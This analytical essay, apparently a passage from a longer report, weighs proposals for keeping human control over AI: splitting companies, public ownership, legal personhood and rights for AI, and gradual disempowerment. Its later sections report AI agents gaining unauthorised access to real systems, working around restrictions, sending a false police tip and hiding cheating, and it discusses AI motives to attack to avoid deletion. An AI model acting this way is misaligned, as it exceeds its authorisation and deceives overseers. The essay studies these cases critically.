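Chesterman sees a strong argument that technology companies "too big to regulate are too big, period". Governments could split such a company into competitors, or make it separate from the businesses that give it power over other companies. For example, a law could bar companies that rent out computing power from also developing frontier models. Google and Amazon could then no longer favour their own models over those of customers such as Anthropic. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could put every other mine on its line at a disadvantage.

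Courts work slowly, though. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge found in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, but a year later refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. American regulators have also lost cases against Microsoft and Meta. Chesterman says only China has successfully broken up technology companies, citing Alibaba's division into six entities. Even that break-up was mild, since the six stayed under one parent company.

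Another difficulty with splitting an AI developer is that it would reduce one company's market power but give two companies the same dangerous system. When a court divides an oil company, each refinery ends up with one owner, but a trained model is a file, and both successor companies would want a copy.

Common-carrier duties would restrict AI companies without changing who owns them. A common carrier, such as a railway or telephone company, must serve every customer on fair and equal terms. Under this duty, cloud companies could no longer decide which AI developers get chips, and model developers could no longer cut off customers who compete with them. The duty on model developers is hard to reconcile with safety, because a developer may have very good reasons not to sell a model that is good at hacking to everyone who asks. Lawmakers could allow refusals on safety grounds, but that would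 give companies back some of the discretion the duty was meant to remove.

### Public ownership

A government could buy chips and let universities, small firms and public agencies use them. This would weaken the cloud companies' power to decide who can do advanced research. California's SB 53 provides for a group to plan such a public cluster, called CalCompute, if the legislature funds it. A modest cluster could help outside researchers test existing models, but it could not compete with the largest developers, given what Anthropic alone expects to spend.

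Nationalisation would transfer control of a company from its owners to the state. Chesterman's precedent is the British act of 1858, which ended the East India Company's rule after the Indian Rebellion and transferred its armies and territories to the Crown. He thinks governments might nationalise AI companies if the companies' systems became essential to security or the economy, though he sees no desire for it now. He notes that Acemoglu and Johnson do not even mention public ownership.

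The act made the rulers of India answerable to Parliament in London, but Indians had no vote there, which makes the precedent less encouraging. A state that took over an AI company might be just as unaccountable to most of the people the company affects, and it would also have police and soldiers.

### Seats for workers and citizens

The remaining proposal is to give people other than owners and executives a say in what companies build and how fast. In large German companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, although the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. A similar rule for AI companies would prevent owners and executives from deciding alone. American screenwriters won a comparable say through their union after going on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from replacing them with AI.

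Choosing the right workers is difficult. Employees of an AI developer often own shares in it, and at OpenAI they helped to defeat the board that was meant to restrain the company. Call-centre staff or translators whose jobs the product might replace have different interests, but they work elsewhere, so seats for citizens, perhaps chosen by lot, would represent them better. At Anthropic, a law could reserve two of the trust's five seats for members of the public. They could not outvote the other three trustees, but they could ask questions and see the answers.

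### Would dispersing power restrain AI or speed up the race?

Supporters of dispersal have a good reply to the charge that they ignore the risk of AI taking power. An AI system can gain control of a society only by overcoming everyone who resists, and those people would have better tools if many organisations ran capable systems. Dispersal could also reduce the danger that every model shares the same weakness, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor. If a few companies can block legislation, none of the bans or licensing rules that others want will pass, so reducing corporate power might have to come first.

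The counterargument is that each new developer adds another chance of disaster. Suppose each developer independently runs a 1% monthly risk of causing a takeover, the figure in the AI Futures Project's example of a cap. The chance of a takeover within a year would then be about 30% with three developers and about 70% with ten. Competition could also raise each developer's risk, because a company that spends six months on testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Amodei already finds it hard to get a few companies to slow down together, partly because of antitrust law.

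The calculation assumes that each of ten developers would be as dangerous as each of three. But if splitting the large companies left nobody able to pay for the biggest training runs, progress would slow and each developer would pose less risk. The number of companies therefore matters less than how many of them can reach the frontier. Such a slowdown seems unlikely to last, though, while investors are willing to provide hundreds of billions of dollars.

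The history of nuclear power gives some support to both sides. In 1953 Eisenhower proposed spreading nuclear materials and knowledge in return for promises not to seek the bomb. Most countries that built reactors never built weapons. But India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Chesterman points out that AI would be harder to contain, because nuclear technology depends on specific materials and AI has far wider uses.

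Changing who owns a company would not by itself make its models controllable. A publicly owned laboratory that trained agents as OpenAI does could lose control of them in the same way, although it might be under less pressure to hurry. Spreading control of AI among competing firms may even speed up gradual disempowerment, since a firm that keeps people in charge could lose business to one that automates faster. For this reason, Acemoglu and Johnson put more hope in unions and voters than in a larger number of firms.

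Much of the conflict disappears if governments disperse authority over AI without dispersing the ability to build it. Spending limits and seats for outsiders weaken the companies' owners without creating new developers. Public compute reserved for testing would do the same, whereas a public cluster for training frontier models would add another developer. Many countries already regulate electricity grids this way. They let one company run the local wires, because duplicate networks would be wasteful, and require it to connect every customer at prices a regulator approves. A small number of licensed AI developers could work under similar duties, provided the industry did not capture the regulator.

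## The case for institutions in which AI systems hold limited power

Breaking up AI companies, licensing them or putting workers on their boards would change which people give AI its orders. Some legal scholars doubt that people will keep giving the orders. They expect AI systems to make more and more decisions that nobody reviews, and they want the law to divide and check that power, as constitutions do with presidents, parliaments and courts. Their proposals range from limiting the authority governments already give AI systems to letting those systems own money.

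### Four centres of power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, though lawmakers keep treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They count a system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its output as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or overrule it. A spreadsheet fails this test, but a bank's fraud detector that freezes accounts may pass. The test does not measure consciousness, and passing it does not make a system a legal person.

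Each actor can hold five kinds of power: economic power, control over information, influence over how people interpret it, authority that people accept as legitimate, and physical force. For now, AI is strongest in the two that concern information. The other actors can check it. People can refuse to use it or strike against it, the state can ban a system or switch it off, and enterprises control its training data and can limit its abilities.

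The checks that AI supposedly holds on the others are less convincing. The article's examples include manipulating people's choices, moving faster than regulators and disrupting markets, which are simply ways of doing harm. An AI system that spreads misinformation doesn't protect anyone from the government the way a court protects citizens from parliament when it strikes down a law. The framework makes more sense as three human actors checking a fourth than as four equals checking one another.

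Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues base their design on James Madison's argument for dividing power both within the American government and between it and the states. Local communities could veto an AI system after an assessment of its likely effects. People could override it in high-stakes decisions, and its authority would expire unless they renewed it. Public, private and open-source developers would compete. At the centre, independent bodies could subpoena evidence, and organisations that used AI would owe a legal duty to the people it affected. The state would have its own AI infrastructure. The law would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims.

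### One benefit claim

The article's example of what can go wrong is a British system for detecting benefit fraud that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result because frontline staff relied on the same opaque output.

Suppose a city wants a similar system that can stop housing payments by itself. Under the federal design, the city must first publish an assessment, and residents can refuse the system. Most residents don't receive housing benefit, so they may well accept it, and the local veto protects the minority who do only if the majority cares about them.

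The system then stops the payments of a cleaner whose working hours change every week. She asks a caseworker to override it. If the system stops 1,000 payments a day and the city has ten caseworkers who each work seven and a half hours, they have four and a half minutes for each case. That is barely enough time to read the file, so most caseworkers will probably trust the system.

The city's legal duty to claimants might let the cleaner sue for her losses, but she would struggle to show what went wrong. The oversight body could do this much more easily, because it can demand the records of every stopped payment and discover that the system treats irregular hours as a sign of fraud. When the system's authority comes up for renewal, the council can see its error rate and refuse.

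A legislature could go further and let AI approve payments but never stop them. The city would then lose some money when the system made a mistake, but the cleaner would not lose her home.

None of this gives the AI system any rights. People lend it authority that they can take back, so the design preserves human primacy, provided the city keeps enough staff to do the work without the system. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn that such arrangements can turn into "governance theater", with many committees and few decisions.

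### When AI writes and enforces the law

The officials who check AI may also depend on it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) describes how AI agents could take on every role in the legal system. Besides having to follow rules, they could sign contracts, bring lawsuits, draft statutes, decide cases and choose whom to punish. ChatGPT has already written a law about water meters, which a Brazilian city passed in 2023.

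An agent that helps write the rules for AI could write lenient ones for itself. Kolt gives the example of an agent that loosens cryptocurrency regulations to make its own transactions easier. He also points out that Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. The company invited the models to help, so they did not have to scheme to take part.

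The usual way to stop people from writing rules in their own favour is to give lawmaking, judging and enforcement to different bodies. This may not work with AI, because agents in all three bodies could run on the same few underlying models. If a city's fraud detector, its caseworkers' AI assistant and the oversight body's auditing tool all ran on one model, they could all miss the same error. Dividing power among AI systems therefore requires separately trained models, or people who can do the checking themselves.

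AI could also damage the rule of law without breaking any law. It could change rules faster than people can read them, justify judgments in ways people can't follow, or set a standard of care that no human can meet. Police now miss most minor offences, which leaves some room for protest and for breaking an unjust law. If AI agents caught every offence, they would remove that room and give enormous power to whoever controlled them.

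Kolt uses the term "legal disempowerment" for the danger that people will lose their role in making and applying law. He wants developers to build agents that obey the law, ideally because the agents treat it as binding even when nobody would punish them for breaking it. But he recognises that this becomes circular if the agents also write the law. A partial answer would be to let only human legislators make certain rules, such as those on shutting down AI systems. Those legislators would have to understand the rules well enough to notice if an AI adviser was steering them.

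### Should AI systems be legal persons?

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Companies are legal persons, and so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) considers two reasons for making AI systems legal persons and rejects both for now.

The first reason to make an AI system a legal person is convenience, since victims would have someone to sue. If a driverless car were a legal person, though, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Companies are also legal persons, but they have people behind them whom a court can hold responsible. The second reason is moral worth. Chesterman thinks no AI system has yet shown evidence of consciousness, and that granting one rights because it talks well would wrongly treat fluent speech as evidence of experience.

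He sums up his position as "guardianship today, openness tomorrow". States could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, or make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could also let AI systems act for people in limited fields, but not in their own name. The city's fraud detector would fit this last arrangement, and the city would pay for its mistakes. An international charter could stop one country from recognising AI on its own and upsetting the others.

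Chesterman is more worried about who will make these decisions in future. He asks whether humanity "will still control the pen that draws that circle" if machines become legal persons. A superintelligence might ignore human law, in which case its legal status would protect nobody. Chesterman also observes that the circle of legal persons rarely shrinks. Granting personhood by mistake would therefore be hard to undo, which makes it a poor subject for experiment by Collingridge's standard.

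### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that it is dangerous to withhold all rights from AI systems that can plan, have roughly human abilities, and pursue goals that people do not share. They consider today's systems too weak to pose this danger.

Under current law, such a system is property. Its owner will want to delete or retrain it, and the state will back the owner. The system therefore has a reason to disable people first, and people who realise this have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with illustrative payoffs:

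| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and each get 1,000, although both would prefer the peaceful 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

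A right not to be switched off would not reliably solve the problem on its own. Suppose people keep the AI system under control but leave it more than 1,000, the amount it needs to prefer obedience to war. If control is worth 5,000, people can give up 1,500 and keep 3,500, which is still better for them than leaving the system alone. If control is worth only 3,999, giving up even 1,000 leaves them with 2,999, and they would rather not make the deal. The system also has little reason to trust a promise that costs people money to keep.

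Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over basic wrongs, because trade benefits both sides. An AI system might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time for its own goals. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more gives both sides something to lose. War would also be wasteful. If it destroyed 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40%. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%.

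The rights would be narrow. AI systems would get no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy, which they could use to hide new abilities. Salib and Goldstein consider political rights "probably superfluous". They also argue that property would make AI easier to punish, since a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose from a fine.

Trade makes peace possible in their model but does not guarantee it. Cooperating becomes each side's best choice if the other cooperates, but attacking is still best if the other attacks. Legal rights would help mainly by giving each side reason to expect peace.

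People would also need something to sell. Comparative advantage suggests that they might have it even if AI were better at everything. If an hour of computing earns $1,000 when an AI system designs drugs, the system loses money by spending that hour on bookkeeping that a person would do for $30. But this no longer holds if computing becomes so plentiful that the system never has to choose between tasks, or if keeping people alive uses energy that it values more than their work. Salib and Goldstein accept these limits, and also that a system powerful enough to win a conflict with almost no losses would have no reason to cooperate. Their plan therefore offers the least protection against the kind of superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

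### Is autonomous AI beyond the law?

All these proposals assume that law can govern autonomous AI. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) disputes this. A court can decide whether a company acted legally when it copied books to train a model. But he argues that the model's own decisions are neither legal nor illegal, because no legal person made them and no punishment can influence the model. He says making the model a legal person would be as pointless as "reading a criminal law statute to a horse".

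Veitch does not think politics can fill the gap. Democracies already fail to control concentrated wealth, and their laws often shield the powerful. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts military and national security uses. Authoritarian states can frighten people, but they can't imprison software that moves across borders or rely on its loyalty. His best example is an agent that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. Such an agent could control money and computing power without answering to any state.

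Veitch's comparison with a horse weakens his argument. The law controls horses well enough without addressing them, by making their owners responsible and requiring fences. Most AI systems also have an owner and run in a data centre with an address. Veitch is more persuasive about agents that have escaped their owners and data centres, but that is a reason to use the law before such agents spread. He calls for new kinds of institution without saying what they would be.

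He also concludes too quickly that sanctions cannot work on AI because it lacks human feelings. A chess program protects its queen without fearing the loss, because losing it makes winning less likely. An AI system that needs money for its goals might avoid fines for the same reason. The practical difficulty is finding the offender. If an agent can copy itself and send its money to the copy, seizing the original's account achieves little. Salib and Goldstein's plan therefore depends on not letting AI copy itself freely, which is probably one of the hardest parts to enforce.

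### Would rights prevent a reversal of power or start one?

Giving AI systems authority that people can withdraw need not start a reversal of power. Letting them accumulate property is riskier, because they could use it to buy weapons, computing power or political influence. Kolt warns that broad rights "could backfire", as they did with corporations, which used their legal status to shape the law for their own ends. Denying AI systems the vote would not keep them out of politics, since corporations influence politics without voting.

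Salib and Goldstein reply that wealth gives an AI system no reason to attack unless it expects to gain more from attacking than from continued trade. They would also attach duties to the rights, so that a system could lose its contracts and property if it used them to become more dangerous to people. They conclude that if the rights affect the danger at all, they are much more likely to reduce it than to increase it.

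This argument addresses the fear of war better than the fear of a peaceful reversal. The AI system that owns most of Bales's imagined town could have acquired its property through contracts that everyone signed willingly. The town would count as a success in a model that measures only payoffs, even though its people no longer decide what happens there. Lawmakers could limit how much AI systems may own and ban them from funding campaigns, but a strict limit on ownership would also reduce the gains from trade that are supposed to keep the peace.

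A similar conflict arises over whether people could take the rights back. Collingridge would want them to be easy to withdraw, but an AI system that expects to lose its rights has little reason to rely on them. Salib and Goldstein's argument implies that people would not want to withdraw rights that make them richer. That may be true of people in general, but it is less true of workers who lose their jobs to an AI-owned business, or of companies that now keep everything their systems earn. Either group might campaign for repeal.

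Governments could test the idea on a small scale, modeled on laws that appoint human guardians to act for rivers. A human trustee could hold a modest fund for an AI system, spend it on requests that passed a safety check, and cancel it if the system deceived its operators. The fund could expire after a year. The trial would give some evidence on whether AI systems respond to these incentives at all, which is the main factual question on which Salib and Goldstein disagree with Veitch. But a good result might not apply to a system powerful enough to take the money without the trustee's approval.

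## Is control already passing from people to AI systems?

A trustee or a legislature could decide how much power to give AI systems and then check how well that worked. People might also hand over control without anyone deciding to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if AI improves only step by step and no system ever plots against anyone.

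### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to do the work. A government that ruins its taxpayers runs out of money, and a dictator whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may quickly lose power. Being needed gives people influence that AI could take away, and this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

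Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-run state with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their rulers need little tax from the public, so they have less need to listen to it. If AI businesses paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, an ordinary country's government would be in a similar position. It could still hold elections, but it would lose less by ignoring them.

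Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because companies need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did the work instead, companies would increasingly produce for other customers, such as AI-run businesses buying chips and electricity.

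Ideas, too, have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without believers. A small early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

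Competition encourages this shift in control. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster one, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Policies meant to protect people can also leave them with less power. If AI took most jobs and the government paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their labor or taxes.

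Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first grow richer while making fewer important decisions, like the residents of Bales's imagined town. Later, AI-run businesses might price them out of land or energy, and by then people would have little left to bargain with.

The least certain step is from being unnecessary to being ignored. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, probably because it was one long before it found oil. So formal rights can outlast economic usefulness, at least for some decades. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has tried to run a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

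### The earlier argument from natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) treats AI systems as an evolving population and argues that competition could cause people to lose control. Natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever things vary, copies keep the traits of the original, and some variants spread better than others. Companies create these conditions when they adapt AI agents to different jobs, copy the ones that do well and drop the rest.

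If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options. Hendrycks therefore expects it to do better overall and other companies to copy it. After many rounds of copying, the most successful agents would be deceptive and power-seeking. AI generations could also pass far faster than human ones, leaving people little time to react.

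Hendrycks's argument depends on AI systems themselves becoming selfish. The version by Kulveit and colleagues does not, since even perfectly obedient systems could make people unnecessary. Hendrycks may also underrate the people who do the selecting. Wolves turned into dogs partly because people kept the ones that didn't bite, and customers can similarly get rid of an agent that lies to them, but only if they notice the lies.

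### Would people push back?

It seems unlikely that people would watch all this happen and do nothing. This is the central point of the best published objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. In its scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have fought over new technologies throughout history. Jedlička borrows a historian's image in which technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

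People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of losing power to AI could set off protests, bans or violent conflict well before AI could replace most workers. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". It would be an open upheaval rather than a quiet decline, and it might not end well.

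*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this objection, although it came out a year and a half earlier. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments regulate markets and that culture influences governments, but they argue that these connections can do harm as easily as good. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence politicians and public attitudes. Limits on AI would also mean giving up some of its benefits, and the larger those benefits, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits.

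So far, events look more like Jedlička's account. American voters' rejection of data centres in November 2026 is the kind of opposition that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out. But the vote doesn't refute the paper's argument, because it took place while companies still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve little. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but it would have to come before companies and governments stopped needing people.

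### How to recognise lost control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly. Economists could track AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would measure how much control people have handed over, but not whether they could take it back.

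A shop manager who lets software order the stock has delegated a task, but she still has control as long as she can overrule the software. If it orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of ten, it has malfunctioned. She loses control if the orders keep going out after she tries to stop them, or if she cannot find out that they need stopping. A reversal of power would require a lasting loss of control of this kind in areas like armies, banks and law-making.

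### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

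A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then examined how staff and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

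Claude was therefore estimating its own share of the work. If it overestimated that share, it probably did so in February too, which makes the rise more believable than the exact level. But the rise may look more dramatic than it was, because if many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it within a few months.

Other evidence points the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult moments in real research. Such choices are much of a lead researcher's work. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

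Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic showed METR a good deal of internal evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove confidential information before publication. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, though it warns that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company.

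Supervision is becoming automatic too. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and according to IT之家, monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000, before they took effect. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software chooses which ones.

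Anthropic's managers chose to delegate this work to Claude, and they can still make decisions that slow it down, as they did when they postponed training their next model. It is less clear whether the staff could do the research without Claude, since people lose skills they stop using.

Evidence of a reversal would include, for example, Anthropic ordering Claude to stop leading a line of research and finding that the work continued, or discovering that Claude had been steering research towards goals nobody at the company had chosen and that nobody could undo the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking both how researchers spend their time and incidents of AI subversion. Data on researchers' time can show that they are delegating work to AI, but only incidents like these could show that people are losing control.

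### AI that out-argues debating champions

People would hand power to an AI system that could change anyone's mind, so the system would not need to seize it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how close AI has come to being this persuasive. In four experiments, 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again.

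The human opponents were not weak. One group consisted of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and received about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers later let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. AI still won every comparison:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
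|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This fits Wiener's point that a machine can surpass people through speed even if it is no wiser than they are.

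Everyone in those experiments had agreed to hear an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

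Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The 1% shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

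One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to arise, 40% of the people in the quiet group never encountered the argument. Those who did shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a real discussion. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

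Velez and colleagues tested a deliberately restrained chatbot on one topic, so a determined company might achieve more. Still, their result agrees with observations outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

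This is reassuring about elections, but less so about the people who make decisions. A minister who regularly asks an AI system which AI rules to adopt is already having the kind of conversation that rarely occurred in the field experiment. A few hundred officials, engineers and safety auditors who consult AI in this way could matter more for a reversal of power than millions of voters, and neither experiment tested people in their position.

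Neither experiment shows lost control, because the AI systems argued for whatever the researchers told them to. This was particularly clear in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), where chatbots could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on their instructions. For now, persuasive AI mainly adds to the power of whoever writes the instructions, which is what worries people who want to curb the companies.

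Someone who changes their mind because an AI system gave them better evidence has not lost control to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. It would be evidence of a reversal if AI systems steered important decisions towards ends that no user or developer had chosen, and the people responsible could not correct this because they relied on the same systems for advice.

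### What happens in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of human influence in real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, replace their judgment about what matters, or lead them to act against their values. In some conversations, Claude encouraged a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

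Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people discussed topics such as relationships. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. Severe cases also became more common over time, and users tended to rate riskier conversations higher. A company that trained its models to please users might therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

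The study measured the potential for harm in a conversation, not what happened to the person afterwards. Most of what it found is voluntary delegation, mixed with a malfunction in which the chatbot agrees too readily. Someone who lets Claude write a difficult message to a partner can still write the next one alone. It would be stronger evidence of lost control if people tried to rely less on a chatbot for such decisions and could not.

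### AI agents that break the rules

AI agents have taken some actions that people did not choose. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet.

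Human error therefore explains part of what happened. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on the exercises they had been given, did not hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. But confusion about whether it was in a simulation cannot fully explain the behavior of one model, Mythos 5. When Anthropic changed one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

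Anthropic reported more cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal. In one case from July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

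These were malfunctions in which Anthropic briefly lost control. Nobody stopped the agents at the time, but the company then suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations, which shows that people could still overrule the system. The two-month delay is more worrying than the tip, for the reason Wiener gave about knowing when to stop a machine. OpenAI's agents came closer to a serious loss of control when they broke into Hugging Face, because they also tried to hide their cheating.

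What an agent's rule-breaking shows about control depends partly on what the agent was trying to achieve. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task is dangerous, but it is still trying to do what someone asked. Breaking rules to keep itself running or to gain more computing power would be much stronger evidence that control was passing to AI.

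Rule-breaking also varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

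Since all of these are current commercial models, the differences suggest that developers can reduce cheating and that it isn't an inevitable result of ability. They also count somewhat against Hendrycks's prediction, because one of the most capable models cheated least. But a single set of results cannot show whether competition is leading to more cheating or less. Even with Astra, which had the lowest rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about 80 cases of cheating.

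A high cheating rate is evidence of malfunction, and it becomes evidence of lost control only if developers try to reduce it and fail. The worst case would be a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. Such a model could do very well on Gray Swan's tracker, so developers also need to compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary work.

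## Does widespread adoption make later regulation too hard?

A company that can still switch off a misbehaving model may find that harder to do each year. Investment, habit, lost skills and political interests can all entrench a technology. If AI is becoming entrenched quickly, lawmakers who wait for better evidence may get it too late to act on it.

### How a technology gains momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes argued that people can shape a technology fairly freely while it is young, but that as it matures, it becomes harder to change and increasingly shapes them. He called this technological momentum.

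One of his cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to combine hydrogen with other substances under high pressure, at first to make ammonia. After the war it had expensive plants and many specialists in the method, so it looked for other uses and began making petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete when oil became cheap. In 1933 BASF's successor, IG Farben, signed an agreement with the new Nazi government that guaranteed it a price for the petrol. The engineers who first made ammonia had not planned any of this.

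Gregory Unruh applied a similar idea to fossil fuels in 1999. He called it carbon lock-in and used it to explain why economies often ignored cleaner methods that would have saved them money. Cars need roads, so governments build them, tax fuel to pay for more, and set up agencies to manage them. Drivers, builders and officials then have reasons to want more roads. Lock-in can end, though. Solar power has spread rapidly since panels became cheap.

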